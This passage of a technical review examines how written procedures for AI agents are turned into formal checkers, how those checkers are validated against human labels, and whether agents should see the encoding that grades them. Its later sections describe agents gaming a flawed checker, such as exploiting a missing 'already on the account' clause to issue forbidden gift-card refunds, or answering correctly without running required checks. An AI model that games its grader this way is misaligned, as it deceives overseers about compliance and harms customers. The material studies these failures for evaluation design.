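Let $P$ again be the set of runs that the prose permits, $E$ the set that the specification permits, and $V$ the set that the verifier accepts. The proof establishes that $V = E$. It doesn't cover the step from the policy to the specification, and no proof about $V$ can reduce the translation loss between $P$ and $E$.

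Suppose the model's specification of R3 leaves out the words "already on the account":

$$r.method = g.result.payment \;\vee\; r.method \text{ is a gift card}$$

A verifier for this formula accepts a refund to a stranger's gift card, and the proof goes through, because the specification accepts it too.

Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors a language model makes when it extracts the verifiers' inputs from the agent's reasoning. The system can read other inputs, such as the name of a tool or the amount of a refund, directly from a structured tool call.

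The table shows what each kind of check establishes and an error at the returns desk that would get past it.

| Check | What it establishes | Error that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The rule is well-formed and uses real tools and fields | R4's limit entered as 2,000 dollars |
| Yu and colleagues' structural checks | Each rule can work with the tools available | No transfer for unidentified customers |
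| Contradiction check | The rules don't conflict | R3 missing altogether |
| Tests written by a model | The rule gives the expected verdict on cases the model thought of | A refund to a stranger's gift card |
| Proof against a specification | The code does exactly what the specification requires | "Already on the account" missing from the specification |

### Which encoding a perfect score was measured against

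Several of these systems report perfect or nearly perfect compliance. What such a figure means depends on the rules used for scoring.

| System | Reported result | Scored against |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' hand-coded rules | No unsafe runs on MedAgentBench | The same 23 rules, out of 88 in the policy |
| He and colleagues' Soteria | No violations in 207 tasks | The specifications that Soteria enforced |
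| *AutoCedar* | A policy that meets the target in all 221 benchmark tasks | Targets supplied with the benchmark |
| Yu and colleagues | All 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would block are violations | Separate rules, written by hand |

A system that blocks every violation of its own rules will show no violations when scored with those rules, unless the software has a bug. Kamath and colleagues also report 100% conformance for their system, but a score based on their printed refund condition would count a refund to someone else's gift card as compliant. *LEANGUARD* rightly keeps its compliance rate separate from the benchmark's task score, but that rate still comes from its own verdicts. A model drafted *LEANGUARD*'s rules and people corrected them, so the accuracy of the rate depends on how well they reviewed the rules.

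*AutoCedar* met every target that came with its benchmark, but when it had to capture the intent itself, its policy matched the correct one in 89.0% of cases.

Scoring against somebody else's encoding is better. *MENTOR* tested its rules on SOPBench's first version, where the benchmark's own code decides whether a run passes. The share of healthcare tasks that a Qwen3 agent passed in all five runs rose from 23% to 92%. SOPBench's formal rules were written before its prose, though, so the prose is probably easier to compile than a real procedure.

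Separate sets of rules can also share a mistake. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals, but both sets wrongly ban cabin-only changes for basic economy passengers. This shared error partly explains the perfect agreement, and it was found only when individual refusals were checked with a second model and the transcripts.

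## Testing an encoding against human judgement

Comparing a checker with a second encoding can't expose a mistake that both contain. To find out whether the returns desk's checker permits the same runs as R1 to R5, the shop needs to compare the checker's verdicts on a sample of runs with labels from people who know the rules. No study since 2025 appears to do all of this for a checker built from an agent's written procedure. Several do parts of it, and others use tests that need few people or none.

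### Choosing the runs

Suppose the desk has logged 2,000 conversations with a refund above 200 dollars, and the agent broke R4 in about 3% of them. A random sample of 100 would contain about three violations, too few to estimate how often the checker misses one. The checker's verdicts can guide the sampling instead. If it flagged 60 conversations and passed 1,940, people could label all 60 and a random tenth of the others (194). The shop would then multiply the number of violations found among those 194 by ten to estimate how many the checker missed.

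It also helps to sample more heavily from runs where missed violations are likely, such as those that pass the constraints but fail the flowchart, or those that led to a complaint. The shop needs to know the sampling rate for each group so that it can scale the results up to all runs.

When Yu and colleagues audited their hand-written checker, they sampled by verdict, taking 30 flagged and 50 unflagged calls from each of two domains. But they used a language model for the second opinion, so the audit could have missed any misreading that the model shared with the checker.

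### Labelling the runs

The labellers should be people who handle returns, not the engineer who wrote the formulas. They need the written rules, the full log and the database records from the time of the run. They shouldn't see the checker's result, because someone who knows the checker flagged a run will go looking for a violation. Annotators for *LatentRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents in business settings, saw the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, the final action and the policies, but not the automatic auditor's output or the labels the benchmark's builders had intended.

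Each labeller should give a separate verdict for each rule: followed, broken, didn't apply, or can't tell from the log. With a single verdict per run, a checker that reports a breach of R4 would seem to agree with a person who saw a breach of R1. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found this kind of mismatch when it compared its system's findings with those of three language models. In 3 of 20 runs by one agent, the rule the system reported wasn't among those the models had marked.

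Two people should label each run independently, and the shop should measure how well they agree before it evaluates the checker. If two experienced clerks can't agree about a rule, the checker's disagreement with either of them is weak evidence that the checker is wrong.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of runs on which two labellers agree can be misleading when violations are rare, because two people who call nearly everything compliant will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

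$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller assigned verdicts at random but kept the same overall rate of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In one sample of 30 runs from *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the three-model committee agreed with people on 24, but kappa was only 0.14. The people found violations in five runs, and the committee caught one of them. Labelling every run compliant would have matched the people's judgements on 25 runs.

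### AgentLTL's grounding check

Elkoussy and Perez provide a useful case to work through. They asked agents 160 questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python code repositories. An agent can answer such a question from memory, so AgentLTL has a predicate that tests whether the answer came from the tools:

$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a):\ e \in \text{out}(\tau)$$

The set $\text{ent}(a)$ contains the identifiers, file paths and numbers that a pattern-matching program finds in the final answer $a$, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ contains all those that appeared in tool results during the run. The answer counts as grounded if everything in $\text{ent}(a)$ is also in $\text{out}(\tau)$.

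Refusals always satisfy the predicate because they name nothing that could fail it. When agents were instructed to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers counted as grounded, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals.

The predicate can also pass a false statement if the values in it came from earlier tool results. At the returns desk, "I've refunded 240 dollars to the card ending 4410" would pass once get_order had returned both numbers, even if the agent had never issued the refund.

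Elkoussy and Perez compared the predicate with a judge that read the whole run and decided whether every factual claim in the answer had support. This judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not a person. The predicate marked 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge 6.4%, and they agreed on 77.6% of runs. By chance, they would both say "grounded" for $0.209 \times 0.064 = 1.3\%$ of runs and both say "not grounded" for $0.791 \times 0.936 = 74.0\%$, which makes $p_e$ about 75.4%. Therefore

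$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between the two verdicts, and conclude that the judge treats the predicate as a necessary but not sufficient condition for grounding. Their own percentages contradict this. Together, the three figures determine the whole table, apart from rounding:

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded | Total |
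|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate: grounded | 2.4% | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| Predicate: not grounded | 4.0% | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

If satisfying the predicate were necessary for the judge to accept an answer, the share of answers that the judge accepted and the predicate rejected would be zero, not 4.0%. Agreement would then be 85.5% and kappa 0.41, even with the same imbalance. But the predicate rejected most of the answers that the judge accepted. Nobody labelled the runs by hand, so the figures don't show which was right.

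### False alarms and missed violations

Once the labels are ready, the shop can compare them with the checker's verdicts, one rule at a time. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really are violations, so it falls with every false alarm. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the checker flags, so it falls with every missed violation. For R4, the labels might look like this:

| | Labelled as violations | Labelled as compliant |
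|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker (all 60 labelled) | 45 | 15 |
| Passed by the checker (194 of 1,940 labelled) | 2 | 192 |

Precision is $45/60 = 75\%$. The two violations in the second row scale up to about 20 among all the passed runs, so recall is $45/(45+20) \approx 69\%$. Without scaling up, recall would wrongly come out as $45/47 \approx 96\%$. The recall estimate is very uncertain because the sample contains only two missed violations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

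Precision depends on how common violations are in the sample. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that promise things they can't deliver, compared a partly rule-based checker with 400 human labels. Precision was 0.69 and recall 0.92 on a sample in which about half the replies were failures. If only one reply in twenty were a failure, and the checker's error rates on failures and non-failures stayed the same, precision would fall below 20%.

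Kappa doesn't show whether a checker tends to miss violations or to flag compliant cases, so precision and recall are more informative. The model judge that Mishra and colleagues tested agreed with people on only 39.6% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.08. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of the cases it flagged were violations. Kappa was almost the same in AgentLTL's comparison, where raw agreement was nearly twice as high.

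Agreement with human judgement on individual rules or types of case can differ from overall agreement. *LatentRiskBench* reports an overall kappa of 0.88 between its auditor and people. But in short cases where the risk was visible in the final action itself, the auditor passed only 73% of the actions that people considered permissible.

Reading a rule's false alarms often shows what went wrong in the translation. *VIGIL* (2026) turns written specifications into monitors for agents. One specification restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the generated rule left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that rescheduled a single event. A total score would have included this error without showing that a word was missing.

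### When labellers disagree

Some disagreements between labellers arise because one of them overlooked a line in the log, and a second look settles them. Others arise because the written procedure is ambiguous. Two clerks could defend opposite verdicts on two refunds made after a single yes, because R2 doesn't say whether one yes can cover more than one refund. If a third clerk broke the tie, the shop's policy would depend on who happened to be labelling.

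The run should go to the manager who owns R2. If she rewrites the rule, the clerks should relabel every run that the new wording affects. The shop should publish the labellers' agreement figures from before and after the rewrite, since the earlier figure shows how clear the original wording was. It shouldn't penalise an agent for breaking a version of the rule that the agent never saw.

Im's two annotators came to agree on policy compliance only after the study narrowed its criterion. Narrowing a criterion is often sensible, but the labels then test a checker only against the narrower rule.

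Until the manager decides, the disputed runs should count as unsettled, and the shop should report how many there are. Leaving them out makes a checker look better. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, had two people label 216 runs. They agreed on 210, and a model evaluator matched them on 202 of those. Excluding the other six hardly affects that result. With a rule like R6, though, the disputed runs could be a large share of the total, and a checker could get an excellent score on the few cases that everyone finds easy.

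### What published studies have compared

Few studies since 2025 check automatic verdicts on agents' compliance against human labels. The table also includes *DynaGuard* (2025), in which three people reviewed the labels in a generated dataset of dialogues and policies. The sample deliberately favoured harder cases but contained conversations, not logs of tool calls.

| Study | What people's labels tested | Cases | Agreement between people | Agreement with people |
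|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | A model judge | 208 | 207 of 208 | 39.6% |
| Im | Benchmark score, model judges and a simple rule-based check | 120 runs | Lowest on policy compliance | On policy compliance, none beat calling every run compliant (68.8%) |
| *Empty Commitments* | A partly rule-based checker | 400 labels | κ = 0.94 | κ = 0.70 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | A committee of three models | 30 runs | κ = 0.52 | κ = 0.14 |
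| *LPS-Bench* | A model evaluator | 216 runs | 97.2% | 96.2% of undisputed runs |
| *DynaGuard* | Generated labels | 743 dialogues | not comparable | κ = 0.85 |

Most of these studies test a language model, and none tests a full set of formulas or state machines derived from a procedure. Mishra and colleagues' labels showed that their judge was unreliable, but not that the fixed programs that replaced it were correct. Researchers often did the annotation, which matters less when the question is whether an agent kept a promise than when the answer depends on how a particular shop works.

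Judging procedure seems harder than judging outcomes. In all three settings tested in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic verifiers agreed with people less often on how an agent worked than on what it achieved. The paper attributes this to process judgements being more subjective.

Because labelling is expensive, developers have mostly relied on other tests, each of which finds some kinds of error and not others.

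### Asking people about runs instead of formulas

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that lets people choose a formula by judging runs. A language model rewrites a requirement in a restricted form of English in which every pattern has a fixed translation into temporal logic, usually producing several candidates. The system then generates runs that satisfy some candidates but not others, and the user accepts or rejects each run.

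The previous discussion of model translations included three candidate formulas for R1: the correct $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$, the too strict $\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id$, and the too loose $\mathsf{F}\,id \to (\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id)$. Two questions are enough to choose between them:

| Run shown to the manager | Her answer | Formula eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about opening hours, and the agent calls no tools | acceptable | $\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id$ |
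| The agent opens an order and never looks anyone up | not acceptable | $\mathsf{F}\,id \to (\neg open\,\mathsf{U}\,id)$ |

ARTEMIS chooses runs that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, so 16 candidates take about four questions. An earlier method that compared candidates in pairs could need 15 questions. ARTEMIS also splits each requirement into parts, so each run involves only a few propositions. On five sets of requirements from fields such as aeronautics, health care and robotics, Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times higher translation accuracy than earlier systems. For requirements with more than ten candidates, manual validation effort fell by a factor of 2.52 on average and 10.83 at most.

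The method can only choose among the candidates it has. All three formulas for R1 allow an agent to identify one customer and then open another's order, so the manager would never see such a run. The runs also specify which propositions are true, so her answers don't test how the checker decides from a real log whether *id* is true.

### Replaying rules on recorded runs

Yu and colleagues test their compiled rules on recordings of an agent that worked without them. For each pair of rule and tool, a program counts the calls in successful runs that the rule would have refused. A rule that would have refused most of the calls in successful runs is probably wrong. The test needs no new labels and no language model.

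Successful runs exposed the reversed telecom rule, which would have refused 47 of their 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the link between a rule and a particular tool instead of deleting the whole rule. They flag any link that refuses at least 90% of calls, because a 100% threshold would have missed this error.

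The 90% threshold finds only gross errors. It missed the airline rule that wrongly stops basic economy passengers from changing cabin. It would also miss a returns-desk identity rule that accepted only email lookups, if most customers gave their email address. A grader has time to read a sample of every rule's refusals, since no action depends on an immediate verdict.

A successful run may also contain violations that the benchmark didn't penalise, so a refusal isn't necessarily a false alarm. Replaying successful runs doesn't reveal missed violations, because a rule that never applies also produces no refusals. *MetaAct* (2026), which generates constraints for agents in simulated environments, partly addresses this by also replaying failed runs to see whether a constraint would have blocked anything in them, though a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the rule.

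### Comparing two generated versions

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use an SMT solver to validate benchmark tasks that a language model generates from a manual. The model writes a scenario from part of the manual, along with checks that a compliant run must pass. Separately, it writes a *world model* of the same part, which specifies when the agent may call each tool and what each call changes. The solver then searches among runs of up to 16 calls for two kinds of conflict:

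- A run passes all the checks but makes a call that the world model forbids. The checks may be too loose, or the world model too strict.
- A run obeys the world model but fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict, or the world model too loose.

One example task is to refund the 240-dollar coffee machine, which hasn't been recalled. If the checks omit approval, the solver finds a run that refunds the money without it. If a check requires a call to check_recall, the solver finds a run that skips the call and goes straight to the supervisor, which R4 permits. A language model chooses which version to repair, and cases that remain unresolved after several rounds go to a person.

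The benchmark includes 285 of the 703 tasks generated in six domains. For these, the solver found no conflict between two model-written versions of the manual. GPT-5.4 wrote both versions, and the solver never compared either with the manual itself, so they could share a misreading.

Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed automatically and found none in which both versions contained the same invented rule. This is encouraging, but they were reviewing their own benchmark and knew that each task had passed. They say the method doesn't certify compliance with the original document and may miss conflicts that appear only in longer runs.

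### Planting errors

The shop can also take a compliant run, change one thing, and see whether the checker's verdict changes when it should. This resembles mutation testing, in which programmers insert bugs into software to see whether the tests catch them. Some of the changes should be harmless, because a checker that flagged every altered run would catch every planted violation.

| Change to the coffee-machine run | Correct verdict | Encoding error that it exposes |
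|---|---|---|
| The agent looks the customer up by name and postcode | compliant | R1 accepts only email lookups |
| The order belongs to a different customer | R1 broken | R1 accepts any successful lookup |
| The refund goes to a gift card that isn't on the account | R3 broken | R3 accepts any gift card |
| The agent checks for a recall again after the refund | compliant | The flowchart forbids harmless lookups |
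| The agent never sends the confirmation | R5 broken | R5's formula lacks "globally" |

Changing one argument and scoring the run again would also have exposed SOP-Bench's failure to check arguments, which *MENTOR* reported.

The share of planted errors that a checker catches doesn't measure its recall on real mistakes, because real agents make mistakes that nobody thought to plant. If the person who wrote the formulas also chooses which errors to plant, they will tend to overlook the same cases in both. A returns clerk who has seen customers try to misuse the refund system would be a better person to choose the errors.

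An engineer can test the labelled sample by planting errors in the encoding. Suppose the engineer deletes the requirement that a gift card already be on the account, and the checker's verdicts on the labelled runs don't change. Then none of those verdicts depends on that requirement, and even perfect agreement with the clerks is no evidence that the checker handles it correctly.

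## Whether agents should see the encoding that grades them

The clerks' labels measure how often a checker is wrong about particular agents, which have normally read the procedure but not the formulas. An agent that also reads the formulas, or learns from their verdicts, may follow the rules more reliably, but it may also make more of the mistakes that the checker can't detect.

### Four levels of exposure

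| Exposure | What the agent gets | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | The written procedure | R1 to R6 |
| Prose plus encoding | The procedure and its formal version | R1 to R6, with formulas for R1, R3, R4 and R5 |
| Feedback | The checker's verdicts during the run | A message that the refund method isn't permitted, and a chance to try again |
| Training | A reward based on the checker's score | Nothing to read, but high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely |

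Feedback reveals an encoding gradually, since the agent learns about a rule only when it tries to break it. Training changes the model itself, so the shop can't undo it by editing the agent's instructions.

### The case for exposure

The argument for showing agents the encoding is that an agent should know the standard the shop applies to it, and the encoding defines that standard more precisely than the prose does.

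The premise about knowing the standard is hard to dispute. R2 doesn't specify whether one yes covers two refunds, so an agent that takes the lenient reading can't know that a strict checker will mark it down. Its score depends partly on whether it guessed the engineer's reading.

The formula is also more precise than the written rule, but that alone doesn't justify showing it to agents. If the manager has decided that one yes can cover a list, she can add that to R2, where the clerks can read it too. If she hasn't decided, the formula shows only how an engineer read the rule. Showing agents the formula makes sense mainly if they follow formal text better than equally complete prose, which experiments can test.

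### The case against exposure

There are three objections to showing agents the encoding. The test would measure how well the agent reads formulas rather than how well it reads the procedure. Most deployed procedures are written in prose, so the test wouldn't match the job. And if the encoding left out any of the procedure's requirements, the agent could see that and skip them without penalty.

The objections about reading and deployment both depend on whether the shop's live agent will have the formulas. If it will, a test without them doesn't match the job. If it gets only R1 to R6, a score earned with the formulas is poor evidence of how it will behave. The objection about shortcuts applies either way.

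### R3 with a faulty checker

Suppose the engineer's formula for R3 leaves out "already on the account", and a customer who paid for the coffee machine by card asks for the 240 dollars to go on her sister's gift card. R3 forbids this, but the checker accepts it because the formula allows a refund to any gift card.

- With prose only, the agent might still make the refund by mistake, but nothing encourages it to.
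- With the encoding as well, the agent has two texts that disagree, and the formula is a reason to give in to a customer who insists. The shop could instruct it to follow the prose wherever the prose is explicit and use the formula only to fill gaps. That would close the loophole if the agent could reliably distinguish a gap from a contradiction.
- With feedback, the agent might first try a PayPal account and receive the reply "use the original payment method or a gift card". If it passes this on, the customer will offer her sister's card.
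- With training, the refund and a refusal earn the same score on R3. If the rest of the reward favours completed requests, the agent will learn to make the refund.

The invented numbers in the table show how misleading the score could become. In 100 conversations the customer wants the refund sent to a PayPal account she didn't use for the purchase, and in another 100 she wants it on her sister's gift card.

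| | Prose only | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses PayPal | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Agent refuses the sister's gift card | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Compliance with R3, according to the checker | 85% | 97.5% |
| Actual compliance with R3 | 75% | 62.5% |

Showing agents the encoding can also hide a checker that is too strict, such as one that accepts only email lookups for R1. With agents that see only the prose procedure, the checker's false alarms would eventually lead somebody to investigate. An agent that has learned from the encoding to insist on an email address triggers no false alarms, so the shop loses the evidence that its formula is wrong.

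### Formal text in the agent's instructions

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of formats in *FlowBench*. They wrote plain-language procedures for 51 scenarios and had people check them. GPT-4 then converted each procedure into Python-like code and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and people checked the conversions. In one test, a model saw the conversation so far and chose the next step. The table gives F1 scores for the model's tool calls when it knew the scenario.

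| Format of the procedure | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| Text | 69.1 | 62.9 | 59.8 |
| Code | 69.0 | 67.0 | 57.9 |
| Flowchart | 75.5 | 73.6 | 65.4 |

Flowcharts did best with all three models, while code beat text with only one. These models are now old. They also received only one format at a time, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent gets a formal version alongside the prose.

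A newer study separates the text from the software that delivers it. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, who are a different group from the one behind NOMOS, worked with SOPBench, whose rules exist in machine-readable form. A program converted those rules into pseudo-code, with a function for each customer goal and a subroutine for each condition that includes how to verify it. On 125 banking tasks, each model worked in three conditions:

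- with the benchmark's official prose
- with the whole pseudo-code program in place of the prose
- with the same program delivered by software that tracks the agent's position and shows only the function it is currently working on

| Model | Official prose | Whole program | Program shown piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
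| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Giving agents the whole program never did worse than giving them the prose, though its gains were statistically significant only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o mini. Piece-by-piece delivery helped the two strongest models when Yu and colleagues combined seven domains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 58 tasks only with piece-by-piece delivery and 19 only without it. This delivery badly hurt the two weakest models. GPT-4o mini often kept running checks after completing the customer's request.

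DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy in refusing forbidden requests rose from 68.6% with the prose to 93.0% with the program and 100% with piece-by-piece delivery, while its accuracy on permitted requests barely changed.

In another test of the same model, Yu and colleagues rewrote the program's content as ordinary prose. The model passed 88.0% of tasks, about the same as with the pseudo-code. It passed 84.8% with the official wording rearranged as code. The model therefore needed clearly structured rules, but they didn't have to be in a formal notation. The official prose had left out details such as which checks may come in any order.

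Schabert and Peters (2026) found similar evidence in *One Step at a Time* when they rewrote the procedures in Amazon's SOP-Bench. Replacing vague verbs with keywords such as MUST and SHOULD had almost no effect. Adding the keywords together with the exact tool for each step, numerical thresholds and instructions for edge cases raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 60.8% to 82.6%.

The rewritten text also made shortcuts easier. Schabert and Peters call a correct answer ungrounded if the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the model could now infer some answers without running the checks. This didn't require an error in the rules, since a precise text can help an agent predict the result of a procedure it hasn't carried out.

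When software released the same text one step at a time, accuracy was 78.0% and only 0.2% of correct answers were ungrounded. Part of the drop in ungrounded correct answers results from the design, since the software withholds each step until the agent reports the previous one. The measure also does not account for the order or arguments of the calls.

If a shop wants to know whether its agent follows R1 to R6, these results favour keeping the formulas out of the agent's instructions and adding every decision the encoder made to the prose.

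### Feedback during the run

*PolicyGuide*, from the same team as Kang and colleagues' verifier, has GPT-5.4 turn each τ²-bench policy into a workflow graph. Before the agent replies to a customer, a second model, the verifier, finds the current position in the graph and gives the agent its next required step. One variant puts the graph in the agent's own instructions and removes the verifier, and another gives the verifier only the written policy. The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four runs.

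| Domain | No help | Agent has the graph | Verifier has only the policy | Verifier has the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph did little in two domains and made its performance much worse in retail. The same graph helped in all three when a separate model tracked the agent's progress. The benefit was largest in telecom, where 27 of the policy's 50 requirements specify an order of steps, compared with 1 of 28 in retail. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the gain over an unaided agent was 1.8 points and not statistically significant. Conversations also took more than five times as long.

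When *MENTOR* blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence from the manual and a call that would make progress. On four domains of MANTRA, this feedback raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs by 14 to 27 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3 to 14 points, and its smallest gains were within the margin of error.

Blocking an agent's calls without guidance can make it less successful. DynaGuard's model, which judges each proposed call, lowered Gemma 4's five-run success on the Operations domain from 51% to 28%. *MENTOR* attributes much of the baselines' weakness to agents repeating blocked calls because they have no guidance on what to do instead.

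Feedback also has to be something the agent can use. Llama 3.1 sometimes gained little from the written advice, but it improved from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% when *MENTOR* instead restricted its word-by-word choices to rule out text that could lead only to a forbidden call. An evaluator should credit that gain to the agent and its safeguard together, because the model would return to its old behaviour without the safeguard.

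Those experiments used different rules to guide the agents and to grade them, but Elkoussy and Perez used the same constraints for both. In their "block-and-warn" setting, the checker blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. In "soft-block", the run ends after three violations of the same constraint. The table shows average compliance scores.

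| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. The other two, which already had the highest scores, got slightly worse. On average, compliance rose by 0.09, but the share of correct final answers rose by only 0.019. Some of the compliance gain is expected because the checker blocked the same calls that would have lowered the score.

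### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to the reference run.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
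| Benchmark tasks with no counterpart in training | 13.3% | 46.7% | 0.606 | 0.724 |
| Two patterns left out of training (39 tasks) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Unfamiliar tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures. Its average number of tool calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so it also stopped making unproductive calls.

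The accuracy figures help because the final answer doesn't depend on the constraints. If the model had only learned to satisfy the formulas, it probably wouldn't have got four times as many answers right. But the reward also included correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score.

The tasks also contained no loophole like the one in R3, because their prompts and constraints came from the same templates. An organization that trains agents on formulas derived from its own written procedures would have less protection against such loopholes.

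### When the same encoding guides and grades

A rising score shows that more runs satisfy the encoding $E$, but not that more runs satisfy the procedure $P$. In the R3 example, fewer runs satisfy $P$ as the score rises. A study can therefore establish more when its grading is more independent of the guidance it gives agents.

| Study | What guided the agent | What graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Text, code or a flowchart | Reference conversations that annotators wrote from the same procedures |
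| Yu and colleagues | A program made from SOPBench's constraints | SOPBench's evaluator, which uses the same constraints |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Constraints from a reference run | The same constraints, plus the final answer |
| *MENTOR* on MANTRA | Rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote from the manual | Checks that GPT-5.4 wrote from the manual |
| *PolicyGuide* | A graph that GPT-5.4 wrote from the policy | τ²-bench's evaluator and, in telecom, a separate rubric |

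In the SOPBench study, the prose and the program come from the same constraints, but the prose omits some of the information in them. The gain from prose to program may therefore come mostly from details that the evaluator enforced and the prose left out. This is a good reason to repair the prose, but it isn't evidence that an agent would do better with a formula that a person had derived from a real procedure, since such a formula usually omits some of the procedure's information.

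### Designs that could separate the two

A second encoding can provide an independent grade. Someone who hasn't seen the engineer's formulas writes another set from the prose procedure, and the agent never sees this set. Both sets then score runs in which the agent saw the engineer's formulas and runs in which it didn't. If seeing the formulas raises the R3 score by 12.5 points under the engineer's set but lowers it by 12.5 under the second set, the agent has found a loophole in the engineer's formulas.

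The telecom rubric in *PolicyGuide* comes closest to this design. Two of the paper's authors separately listed the required steps and their order from the raw policy, then settled their differences. The rubric covered identification, diagnosis, consent, the order of corrections and a final check. Over 160 runs, the share that reached the right outcome and passed every check rose from 17.5% without the guide to 56.2% with it. Of the guided runs that reached the right outcome, 63.4% passed every check, and the rest skipped or misordered a step. The main weakness is that the rubric's authors had also built the guide and compared its graph with the policy, so both could contain the same misreading.

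Human labels are better still, but the shop has to collect new ones after exposing the agent to the encoding. In the invented R3 example, the prose-only agent makes 50 forbidden refunds and the checker catches the 30 to PayPal, a recall of 60%. After exposure, the agent makes 75 forbidden refunds and the checker catches 5, a recall of about 7%. The recall measured before exposure would overstate how much the checker now catches. The clerks should label a mix of runs from both agents without knowing which agent produced each run.

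The most direct test of the shortcut objection is to give one group of agents the correct formula for R3 and another a deliberately faulty version that accepts any gift card. Simulated customers ask both groups for refunds to a relative's card. If the faulty formula raised the rate of forbidden refunds from 20% to 40%, about 80 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the same probability would take about 430 per group. None of the studies above reports such a test, although simulated customers make it inexpensive to run.
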